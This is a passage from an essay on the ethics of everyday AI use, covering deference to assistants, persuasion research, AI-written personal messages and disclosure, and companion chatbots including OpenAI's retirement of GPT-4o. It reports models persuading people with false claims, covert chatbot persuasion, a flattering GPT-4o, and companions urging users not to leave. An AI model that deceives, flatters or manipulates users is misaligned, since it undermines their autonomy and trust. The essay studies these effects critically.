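Danaher considers the condition about manipulation the most challenging. He doubts that assistants will openly coerce people. He also points out that nobody's preferences are entirely their own making, and that the Church once shaped ordinary Europeans' choices far more restrictively than any app does. He worries more about the commercial aims of the companies that build most assistants. The legal scholar Karen Yeung has warned of "hypernudging", in which software keeps adjusting how it presents options as it learns what works on a particular person. Danaher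 suggests avoiding an assistant when there are few options to sort through and the user objects to the motives of the company behind it. The assistants he had in mind ranked options but could hardly argue for them.

### How far a conversation can move people

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them. On this view, an assistant may change the woman's mind about the promotion without making her less independent, as long as it does so with reasons she can examine.

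*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can change minds. AI systems competed with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers, to change people's views on British policies. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. On a 100-point scale, AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

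The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

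These results make Simon's distinction harder to apply. Conversations lasted about 14 minutes, so the AI made more than two claims a minute. Its reasons were visible, but nobody could have inspected them all at that rate. A person may therefore be free to reject each claim without having a real opportunity to do so.

The quality of an assistant's claims depends largely on its developer. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points even when it was not told to persuade and only gave facts and counterarguments. The effect was much weaker without facts and arguments, which suggests that people respond to reasons. But *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that models allowed to lie could also substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories,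 and that people trusted AI more after those conversations than after ones debunking the theories. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced the increase in belief.

Two findings suggest that influence in ordinary use may be much smaller. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and after eight weeks their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate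 the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not appeared in the real world.

This is more reassuring about elections than about the promotion. Economic policy may seldom come up in eight weeks of ordinary use, but the woman brings up her own life every day, and she started the open conversation about the job herself. Her opinion may drift back within months, but by then she will have signed the contract. She does know far more about her own life than most people know about economic policy, though, and the assistant has no instruction to talk her into anything. The lack of an instruction offers limited protection, because *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found in an experiment with voice conversations that people's opinions shifted even when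 the AI had not been told to persuade them.

Covert argument is unacceptable even though its effect is small. A company that secretly had its chatbot argue against its users would be trying to manipulate them, which would wrong them even if it failed.

People may also defend their views less vigorously against a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant received replies from a language model, but some believed the replies came from a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. If a friend had told the woman that her son was old enough to manage, she might have objected that he had been getting into trouble after school.

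### Deferring on what matters

The case for deferring to an assistant on medical facts rests on its accuracy, which researchers can measure by checking its answers against the eventual diagnosis. Nobody has measured the accuracy of its advice about promotions in this way, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Parts of her question are factual, though. An assistant may know more than she does about how the extra pay would affect her taxes or how teenagers fare when a parent works late, and she can defer to it on these points as she would on the causes of a swollen leg. She has less reason to defer about what she wants from her life. She can be wrong about that, since people often mispredict what will make them happy, but she has a lifetime of evidence that the assistant lacks.

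What she owes her son is a different kind of question. The answer does not depend only on her preferences, and an outsider may see that she is being selfish or giving up too much. People have always taken such questions to priests and older relatives, so it is not absurd to ask a well-read machine. But if she accepts its conclusion without its reasons, she cannot explain the decision to her son, and she will not know when to reconsider it. Wanting to understand was a poor reason to override better advice about the swollen leg. It counts for more here because the assistant has no record of accuracy on such questions, so its reasons are almost all she has to judge the advice by. If those reasons convince her, she is using her own judgment and no longer deferring to the assistant.

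*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice from an older version of ChatGPT changed people's judgments about a moral dilemma whether or not the advice came with an argument. One suggested explanation is that people find dilemmas burdensome and welcome relief. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that advice with reasoning was about as influential as social pressure from other people, and that unexplained advice had less influence. Many participants who saw the reasoning spoke of the AI's intellectual superiority and lack of emotional bias, so the reasoning may have swayed them partly by making the AI seem qualified to judge. That would be less reassuring for autonomy than if the argument alone had persuaded them.

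Sharma and colleagues go further and argue that each person must discover her own values. An AI that substitutes its judgment for hers therefore risks disempowering her, even if its intentions are good. This is reasonable for the woman's ambitions but less so for moral questions. If a man sincerely believes that his wife should obey him, helping him live by that belief benefits no one. An assistant can tell him that he is wrong and explain why, and he remains free to disagree.

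A popular assistant also calls for caution because it influences far more people than a priest or relative does. An aunt who thinks everyone should put work first will influence one family, but an assistant with the same leaning will push a great many families in that direction. Danaher observes that this concentration at least makes it easier to find out who is responsible, but somebody has to notice the leaning first.

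### People who feel more in control

Many regular users would say that this does not describe them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025 for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Nearly all of them used a chatbot every day, and they most often reported a greater sense of agency, meaning an ability to shape their lives. The parent of an autistic boy had learned enough to judge whether clinicians knew their subject. A business owner said that a chatbot had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Ten hours before a meeting with investors, it failed to produce a presentation it had promised her, but she kept using it.

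Telling this woman that she had been disempowered would be condescending. Sharma and colleagues looked for risks and did not count benefits, and their method might well have flagged some of the conversations that helped people most. Another participant, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family, credited her chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A chatbot that helps with such things will probably judge someone's character.

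The study has limits. People whom chatbots had let down had probably stopped using them daily, so they were unlikely to take part. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research and employed some of the researchers. The researchers warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of abilities that people will need later. Several participants feared the same. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself that he was getting dumb.

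A person's sense of agency is good evidence about some things and poor evidence about others. Danaher seems right that nobody else can overrule a person's judgment about whether a choice has made her happy. But her judgment is not final on whether her beliefs are true or whether someone has manipulated her, since successful manipulation feels like making up one's own mind. In the ratings Sharma and colleagues studied, users who had adopted false beliefs were more satisfied than average. Results outside the conversation are better evidence. The parent can find out whether the clinicians' answers prove correct, but nobody can check the business owner's estimate that AI had taken her from 60% to over 80% of her potential.

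The two studies also agree more than they seem to. Beacock and colleagues found the largest reported gains among people whose lives were unstable, and more deference among those who doubted their own judgment. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment in conversations with vulnerable users. The people who benefit most may therefore also be most at risk, and simply telling them to use chatbots less could deprive them of help they can't get elsewhere.

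The woman can let the assistant choose her phone contract, because a mistake would do little harm and she can switch later. Before deciding on the promotion, she should write down what she would gain and what she would miss, so she will notice if the conversation changes her priorities. Then she can ask the assistant for the best case against accepting and for options other than yes or no, and challenge its answers as she would a friend's. She should also talk to her son, who knows better than the assistant how he would spend three evenings a week alone.

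## Sending people messages written by AI

A woman has four things to write this week: an overdue condolence note to a colleague, an apology to her sister, a speech for a friend's wedding, and a request to the plumber for an invoice. A chatbot could draft all four in a couple of minutes. TIME (2026) reports that people increasingly consult chatbots for such things, including apologies and breakups.

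Suppose a customer uses AI to write a message asking her plumber for an invoice. He needs to know which job the invoice is for and where to send it. If those details are right, he loses nothing because a program wrote the message, and she doesn't owe him an explanation. *The Intercepted Self*, by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, classes stock replies as formal, repetitive output that involves little of the writer's self even without AI.

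Her sister is in a different position, because an apology is supposed to tell her that the woman knows what she did and regrets it. A chatbot can write a graceful admission whether or not the woman believes it. The colleague doesn't need an admission or information, but he might be glad to know that somebody at work thought about him and his father for a while. The wedding guests mostly want to enjoy themselves and wouldn't care who suggested a joke, though the couple would like to hear what their friend thinks of them.

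### Whether an automated message deceives

In 2014 the American philosopher Evan Selinger objected to apps that sent affectionate texts for their users. One of them, BroApp, was meant to let men spend more time with friends while their girlfriends kept receiving messages. Danaher finds two main arguments in Selinger's articles, one about deception and one about attention.

According to the argument from deception, intimate partners have committed themselves to being sincere, and a man who has an app say "I miss you" treats that commitment as an obstacle. Danaher thinks this argument is weak because white lies sometimes help a relationship, and automating a message does not in itself involve any intent to mislead. For example, a man might ask Siri on Monday to text his partner affectionate messages at three random times that week. Since he dictated the messages and means them, Danaher thinks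 he need not be deceiving her.

The random times in this example seem to have no purpose except to make the messages look spontaneous. If his partner believes that he suddenly thought of her on Wednesday afternoon, he has misled her, even though every sentence is true. He could fix this by telling her about the arrangement, which she might find charming.

Danaher also dictated the messages in his example, whereas the chatbot chose the words of the condolence note. That alone doesn't make the note insincere. People who send printed sympathy cards also use a stranger's words, and this is widely accepted. But the recipient of a card knows that the sender didn't write the verse, while the reader of a personal note normally assumes that the sender wrote it. So it matters what the draft leads the colleague to believe. The sender can truthfully say "I'm so sorry about your father" in words the chatbot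 chose, but "I've spent all morning looking for the right words" would be a lie.

### Messages that depend on attention

Selinger's argument from attention is that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person and deliberately putting a feeling into words. An app that takes over such a message removes what makes it valuable. Danaher considers this about as close to an objection in principle as critics of AI assistants are likely to get, but he thinks it applies to few messages. If his partner asks him to text her when he arrives after a long journey, for example, she wants to know that he is safe, and an automatic message would do. When a message matters for both the attention behind it and its effect, he suggests that people write it themselves at least some of the time.

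His version of the argument requires the attention to be immediate, which is too strict for letters. A condolence note is no worse for taking three evenings to write. Thinking about the recipient at some point seems to be what matters, and a sender can still do that with a chatbot. The woman could spend half an hour on the draft, cutting the phrases that would fit any death and adding a story her colleague once told her about his father. But the draft already looks finished, so she can easily skip the thinking.

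This may explain a reaction that puzzled the Prindle Institute (2023). Many people were upset by a letter that Vanderbilt University wrote with ChatGPT, and the university apologised, although nothing in the letter was insincere or badly worded. Perhaps readers had hoped that someone in charge had stopped to think about them, and then learned that this might not have happened.

### How recipients judge the sender

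In February 2026 a court in Christchurch, New Zealand, sentenced a woman who had burned down her rented house and assaulted people who came to help her. The judge asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse and saw at once that the apology letters she had sent came from a similar source, according to ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*. Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* reports that he did not think poorly of her for using AI, since "not all of us are as good with words as others", but he said the letters did little to convince him of her remorse. He reduced her sentence by 5% for remorse, rather than the 10% her lawyer had asked for.

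His reasoning seems right. A letter of apology is evidence of remorse partly because people who feel none are less likely to take the trouble to write one. When anyone can produce a good letter in a minute, people with and without remorse will send similar letters. The prosecutor accepted that using AI didn't show a lack of remorse, and the judge's reasoning required only that the letters showed little either way. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested the same idea with messages of apology or blame. Readers treated messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

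Many people judge more harshly than he did. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, a paper from the University of Kent, describes six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues with 3,935 British participants. Participants thought worse of people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, but much less so for computer code or daily schedules. They saw the senders of personal messages as lazier, less caring and less trustworthy, even when the senders had finished the work themselves, had good reasons for using AI and admitted it. The woman's colleague might therefore think less of her after finding out, even though she spent half an hour improving the draft.

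*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) examines how the amount of AI writing in a text affects readers' opinions of its author. In the experiment, 261 people in Japan read texts such as a news report, a diary entry and a letter to a friend in hospital, and rated the authors. The researchers then told them what percentage of each text AI had generated or edited, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and the percentages were invented. The higher the stated percentage, the more the author's ratings fell. Trust and goodwill toward the author fell most for messages to friends. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after being told that AI had supplied just 10% of it.

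Those readers learned about the AI only after forming an impression, which is more like discovering that someone hid it than being told at the start. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the downside of being open from the beginning.

People respond better to work messages that a person helped write. For *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins asked 547 people to read an email or a social media post in favour of remote work, then told them how the sender had written it. These are the average ratings of the sender's trustworthiness, out of seven.

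| How the sender wrote it | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| With AI helping to refine it | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote it without oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

For the email, the difference between writing alone and writing with AI help was too small to be reliable. Participants rated the importance of disclosure at 5.40 out of 7 and did not expect an admission of AI help to lower their opinion of a text. Sahebi and colleagues call it a paradox that people ask for disclosure and then penalise it, but for emails that a person wrote with some help, the participants' prediction was roughly correct.

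The broadest evidence comes from *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which studied disclosure by people including supervisors, subordinates and professors, in tasks from communication to data analysis and art. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, those who admitted using AI consistently lost trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and the loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it.

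### How often people suspect AI

Recipients can penalize a sender for using AI only if they know or suspect it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports a November 2024 experiment in which 647 Americans read an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you message from a friend, feedback from a colleague, or an application for a job as a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT wrote all the emails. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written the whole email, others that AI had, and others that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI, as is usual in real life.

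The researchers combined ten ratings of Alex, such as sincerity and diligence, into a score on which zero was average. Alex scored 0.39 as the author and −0.94 as someone who had sent an AI's text unchanged. The group told nothing about who wrote the email gave Alex 0.43, so they apparently assumed a human had written it. Those who knew it could be either gave 0.13. If people who are unsure average their impressions of the two cases, weighted by how likely each seems, this group put the chance that AI wrote the email at about 19%.

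Zhu and Molnar find this striking because 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But the comparison is misleading, because participants had done so on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, and sometimes only for editing. AI had probably written well below 19% of all messages from start to finish, so people who considered that a message might be AI-written may have been suspicious enough. The surprising result is that people who weren't prompted did not seem to consider this at all.

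A second experiment seven months later, with 654 people and messages that included an apology for a cancelled dinner, gave the same result. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that even heavy users of AI were no more likely to suspect others of using it. Participants still judged senders less favorably when they knew the senders had used AI, because they believed that the senders had made less mental effort and that the text reflected the senders' feelings less accurately.

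Alex was fictional, so participants had no earlier messages to compare with the new one. The woman's sister has received thousands of texts from her and would probably notice a sudden change in style, such as three balanced paragraphs that include the word "accountability". The experiments may therefore understate how often close friends and relatives notice that a message was written by AI.

There is little sign so far that the general public is becoming more forgiving. University of Arizona researchers say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade, and seven months is too short to tell. Familiarity with AI seems to help somewhat. The University of Michigan reports that frequent users penalised disclosed AI use slightly less in Zhu and Molnar's experiments. The Japanese readers who knew more about AI were also more tolerant. *LLM or Human?* (2026) even found that machine-learning experts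 trusted research summaries more when the authors disclosed AI help. Many of these experts favoured disclosure in principle, and they may have suspected AI anyway, so an admission could settle the question, which is less likely with a love letter.

### People who need help with the words

The defence lawyer in Christchurch argued that some defendants can't find the right words and would look for help elsewhere if they didn't have AI. Many people struggle to find the right words for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Someone writing in a second language may know what she wants to say to a grieving colleague but fear that it will sound cold or comically formal. If she would otherwise say nothing, the colleague is better off getting a message written with AI.

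Zhu and Molnar cite a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had written an apology with AI, but the effect was milder when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar. This difference makes sense because a translated apology still contains the sender's own admission.

A man who freezes whenever he has to write about feelings may need help working out what he wants to say in a condolence note, even if his grammar is fine. A chatbot can ask him what he remembers about the person who died and what he would like the family to know, and he can write the note from his answers. The note will then express his own thoughts, though writing it this way takes longer than asking the chatbot for a finished one.

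Drafting help can also be unfair. Molnar told Dolan that people who can't or won't use AI may seem less articulate than those who use it secretly. A shy person who writes two clumsy lines may seem to care less than someone who sends a polished page without thinking. Polish was never very good evidence of kindness, so readers could correct for this by giving it less weight.

### Whether to tell the recipient

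The experiments mostly suggest that someone who cares only about her reputation should not disclose her AI use. Suppose that admitting it would lower someone's trust in her by two points and that being exposed would lower it by three. She would then do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure were above two thirds, and strangers hardly ever suspect AI use. Disclosure may not make her seem much more honest either. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research from 2021 and 2022 in which people rated open use of AI as more acceptable than secret use when they compared the two directly (3.41 against 2.72 out of five). When separate groups judged each kind of use, the difference was small and unreliable. Recipients are in a similar position to those separate groups, because they have no secretly AI-written message to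 compare with the disclosed one.

But a sender who doesn't mention using AI because the reader would think less of her is relying on the reader's mistake. If her sister forgives her because the apology seems to show that the sender has finally understood, when she hasn't, the sender has obtained forgiveness under false pretences. That is a good reason for her to be open about using AI, or to write the apology herself.

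People don't have to disclose every use of AI. An employee whose manager looks down on foreigners has no duty to tell him that software corrected her English, just as she has no duty to mention using a dictionary. He would think less of her if he knew, but he has no good reason to. Senders owe readers disclosure when a message would otherwise give them a false belief about the sender that they have good reason to care about. By this standard, senders owe no disclosure to the plumber or to wedding guests who laugh at a borrowed joke. But the couple could legitimately complain if the chatbot had largely made up the friendship described in the speech.

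Some people will think this too lax. One participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) thought that people should admit it "anytime you use AI for anything". A rule like that is simple and leaves no room for self-serving exceptions. But if every email carried a notice because a program had fixed a comma, readers would soon ignore the notices, including the few that mattered. (Whether the law should require disclosure is a question for a later case.)

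Senders who owe disclosure should say what the AI did. Another participant in the same study wanted to be open but feared that readers would assume the AI had done more than it had. That fear is realistic. Sahebi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people assumed that news headlines with an AI label were entirely machine-made, with no human oversight. "I wrote this in Polish and ChatGPT translated it" is more informative than "written with AI", and probably less damaging.

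Some messages fail even if the sender discloses that AI wrote them. A condolence note that credited a chatbot, for example, would comfort hardly anyone. If disclosure would spoil a message, the recipient probably wants something from the sender that the draft lacks, and the sender would do better to add it than to hide the AI's role.

Hiding AI use also harms people who write their own messages. Based on the scores in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that Alex had used AI would rate Alex at about −0.28, even if Alex had written every word. As more people find out that they have been moved by unedited AI text, this suspicion is likely to spread, and sincere writers will get less credit for their effort. Because a single hidden draft adds almost nothing to the suspicion, a shared norm against hiding AI use would work better than relying on each sender's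 self-interest.

### Passing on text one has not read

At work, a more common problem is a colleague who asks a chatbot to summarize a meeting and forwards three pages to everyone without reading them. No one's feelings are at stake, and labeling the summary as AI-written would not help much. The sender saves perhaps 20 minutes, but if eight people each spend five minutes looking for the one decision that concerns them, they spend 40 minutes in total. They also have to find any errors in the summary, although the sender attended the meeting and they may not have.

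A reasonable rule of etiquette is to read AI text before sending it and to take responsibility for it as if one had written it. The sender can usually cut and check a text with less effort than its readers can, because he knows what he wanted to say and the work is done once rather than by each reader. If he has no time to read a three-page AI draft, he could send the four lines of notes he gave the chatbot, since they contain everything he contributed.

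The experiment by Sahebi and colleagues gives this rule some support, since nearly all the loss of trust in the work email occurred when AI had written it without the sender's oversight. But the sender of the more trusted version had also written part of the email, so it isn't clear that reading alone would have been enough. Similarly, some of the Japanese readers complained that with factual texts they couldn't tell whether the author had checked what the AI supplied, so they didn't know how far to trust him.

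The same rule applies to private messages, where the sender may have more to lose. Some Claude users who sent AI-scripted messages to partners and relatives soon regretted it. Reading a draft slowly, as the recipient would, gives the sender a chance to catch a message they would regret before sending it. An agent that sends messages unprompted removes that chance, which is one risk of giving it access to an inbox.

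The woman can let the chatbot write to the plumber, and she can try out her wedding jokes on it. She should write the apology herself, starting with the three cancellations. For her colleague, she could put the draft aside, say plainly that she is sorry, and then write down the story he once told her about his father. The note would be short and a little awkward, and she could send it today.

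## Treating a chatbot as a friend or partner

A woman has talked to a chatbot about her marriage most nights since the spring, after her husband has gone to bed. It asks about things she mentioned weeks ago and never sounds tired of the subject, and she has begun to save up remarks for it during the day. She would not call it a friend in front of other people, but she would miss it if it changed or disappeared, and she has no say in whether that happens.

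Many users of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that often sided with people in their quarrels, learned this about their chatbot in August 2025.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 as a general assistant, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as attachment to a model, increased shortly after the launch.

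On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Within hours people were posting petitions and farewells under the hashtag #keep4o. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), one student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* dates its return for paying subscribers to 9 August, but Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman promised it on Sunday 10 August.

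Subscribers who got GPT-4o back could not always rely on having it. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who valued GPT-4o for its comfort could therefore lose it just when they were upset. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did, though a version remained available to programmers.

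OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models offered more warmth and control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had also restored the model only for subscribers, so the figure doesn't show how many non-subscribers would have chosen it.

OpenAI had a better reason than low demand for retiring the model. Wu notes that the company counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. It would be hard to argue that a company must keep a flattering model running for as long as anyone loves it, though a company can still handle a justified retirement badly.

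### What the users had lost

Lai and a second coder read 1,482 English posts from the nine days after GPT-4o's removal. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to it as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users had named their companion and did not think it could survive a change of model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Many others objected mainly to having no choice. About half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" also mentioned users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest.

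Wu followed the protest until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Hardly any posts discussed which chatbot to move to.

These numbers describe a small and vocal group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. People write for an audience on social media, and the posts leave out anyone who grieved privately. The posts can show what the loss meant to some users but not how common such a loss was.

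In an earlier study of Replika, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 users recruited from Reddit forums about the app. These users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. The company ended sexual role play, the change mentioned earlier, in February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority intervened. Users who had flirted with their companion the day before now got the reply "let's change the subject". Their posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. In March the company offered existing users their old companions back.

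Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who led that research, has since compared the two events in a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). He reports that both changes provoked expressions of loss, but that the reaction was stronger among Replika users. He also cites a survey in which ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship they were asked about. Most of the people who lost GPT-4o had probably lost a tool they liked. For a minority it was much more than that, and the company could not identify them from a usage figure.

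### Whether it can be friendship

Aristotle held that friends wish each other well for the other's sake, and that both know it. As far as anyone can tell, a chatbot does not wish anyone well or ill. It cannot give up an evening for its user, and it loses nothing if the user forgets about it. In 2002 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued more harshly that owners of robot pets benefit much from them only by deluding themselves about what they are, and that it is wrong to design products that encourage the delusion.

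Defenders reply that the comfort is real whatever its source, and that users usually know they are talking to a chatbot. Danaher went further in a 2019 article on robot friendship. He argued that people can't observe even a human friend's goodwill directly and must infer it from behaviour, so a machine that consistently behaved like a friend would have a similar claim to be one.

That argument is unconvincing for present chatbots, because people have evidence about them beyond their behavior. A friend's kindness is evidence that she cares, partly because people who don't care tend to stop being kind when it becomes inconvenient. Kindness never inconveniences a chatbot, and its developers trained it to give answers that people like. Warm words from a chatbot are therefore much weaker evidence of goodwill than the same words from a friend.

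Users mostly know what they are talking to, but this evidently doesn't prevent them from feeling that somebody is there. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of whom described them as romantic partners. Some had set timers that activated the program, which then determined whether to send them a message. They understood how this worked and still felt that the companion had chosen to write.

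Calling these women deluded would be unfair. They know the chatbot isn't a person, just as a reader who cries over a character in a novel knows the character isn't real. But unlike a novel, a chatbot adapts to its user and can ask her not to leave. This makes it easier for her to forget what it is, so knowing the truth protects her less.

The argument from mutual care is right about what friendship is, but it doesn't show that talking to a chatbot is bad, because many good things in people's lives are not mutual. A widower may talk to a photograph of his wife every evening, and few people would think he should stop because she can't answer. A one-sided relationship becomes a problem when it replaces mutual ones, or when someone makes sacrifices for a partner that can't benefit from them. Even if neither happens, the woman misses the chance to listen to someone else, as she sometimes would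 with a friend.

### Four standards for judging the relationship

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini and colleagues (2024) ask whether a relationship between a user and an AI assistant is appropriate. They take their standards from good relationships between people: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. Roughly, the relationship should do the user good, leave room for her to develop, respect her choices, and come with a real commitment to her needs. These standards differ from relational norms, which only describe what people expect.

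OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o fell short most clearly on care. Manzini and colleagues warn that people may come to depend on assistants without an adequate commitment from the provider. OpenAI had not promised anyone that GPT-4o would last, but it had sold subscriptions to a product whose manner invited people to rely on it. Only the company could make that commitment, because the chatbot had no control over its own future.

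Two weeks' notice was an improvement on August, when one user wished she had had "a chance to say goodbye". Companies could do more than give notice. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) observe in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform has deliberately designed how such relationships end. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. None of these would satisfy someone who believes her companion is the old model, and keeping every model available would be expensive. But an archive costs little, and a person who has lost something she valued may be glad to have a record of it.

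Benefit and flourishing depend on what the relationship does to people, which researchers can partly measure.

### What the trials found

The best-supported benefit is short-term comfort. De Freitas summarises experiments, some of them his own, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Feeling heard seemed to account for most of the relief. People who used the companion every day for a week felt better after each session, but the benefit did not build up over the week.

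In another experiment, people who texted daily with a randomly chosen peer became less lonely than people who texted with a supportive chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison may have favoured the humans. The finding also doesn't help someone who has nobody to text.

Only a few longer trials have compared a companion with no AI at all. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. De Freitas reports that among the 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and that the word games were more habit-forming. He co-authored a six-week trial in which students with a wellness companion ended up with better well-being than students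 without one. The students without the companion were given nothing in its place, so some of the gain may have come from expecting to feel better.

Both trials gave participants a companion, whereas most users seek one out. The results are reassuring about an ordinary person who tries a companion for a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence about someone who has had one for two years.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. They had 981 people use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, participants were very slightly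 less lonely and also spent slightly less time with other people. Because the trial had no comparison group without AI, either change could have come from the season.

In the trial's most quoted result, people who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without the chatbot causing either change.

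Random assignment gives better evidence about the effects of conversation type, and the results are mixed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users did a little better than text users. These comparisons adjust for time spent, which differed between the groups, so they are slightly less reliable than random assignment would normally make them. Average use was about five minutes a day, and most participants had never used a companion app, so the trial is weak evidence about heavy users.

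In one of the best-designed studies so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for fourteen days became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI.

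More than four in five participants said they mostly used AI for productivity rather than companionship, so the result suggests that even a chatbot that only answers questions can replace small occasions for contact, such as asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet. However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to a break from technology may make an effort to go out. The difference in loneliness was also still present two weeks after those who took the break started using AI again. That would make sense if they had picked up new habits, but would be surprising if the AI itself had been making them lonely from day to day.

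### What happens over a year

It is hard to run a trial on people who choose AI companions and keep them for a long time. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey also tended to use them more for companionship a year later, whether or not they had started using them for that.

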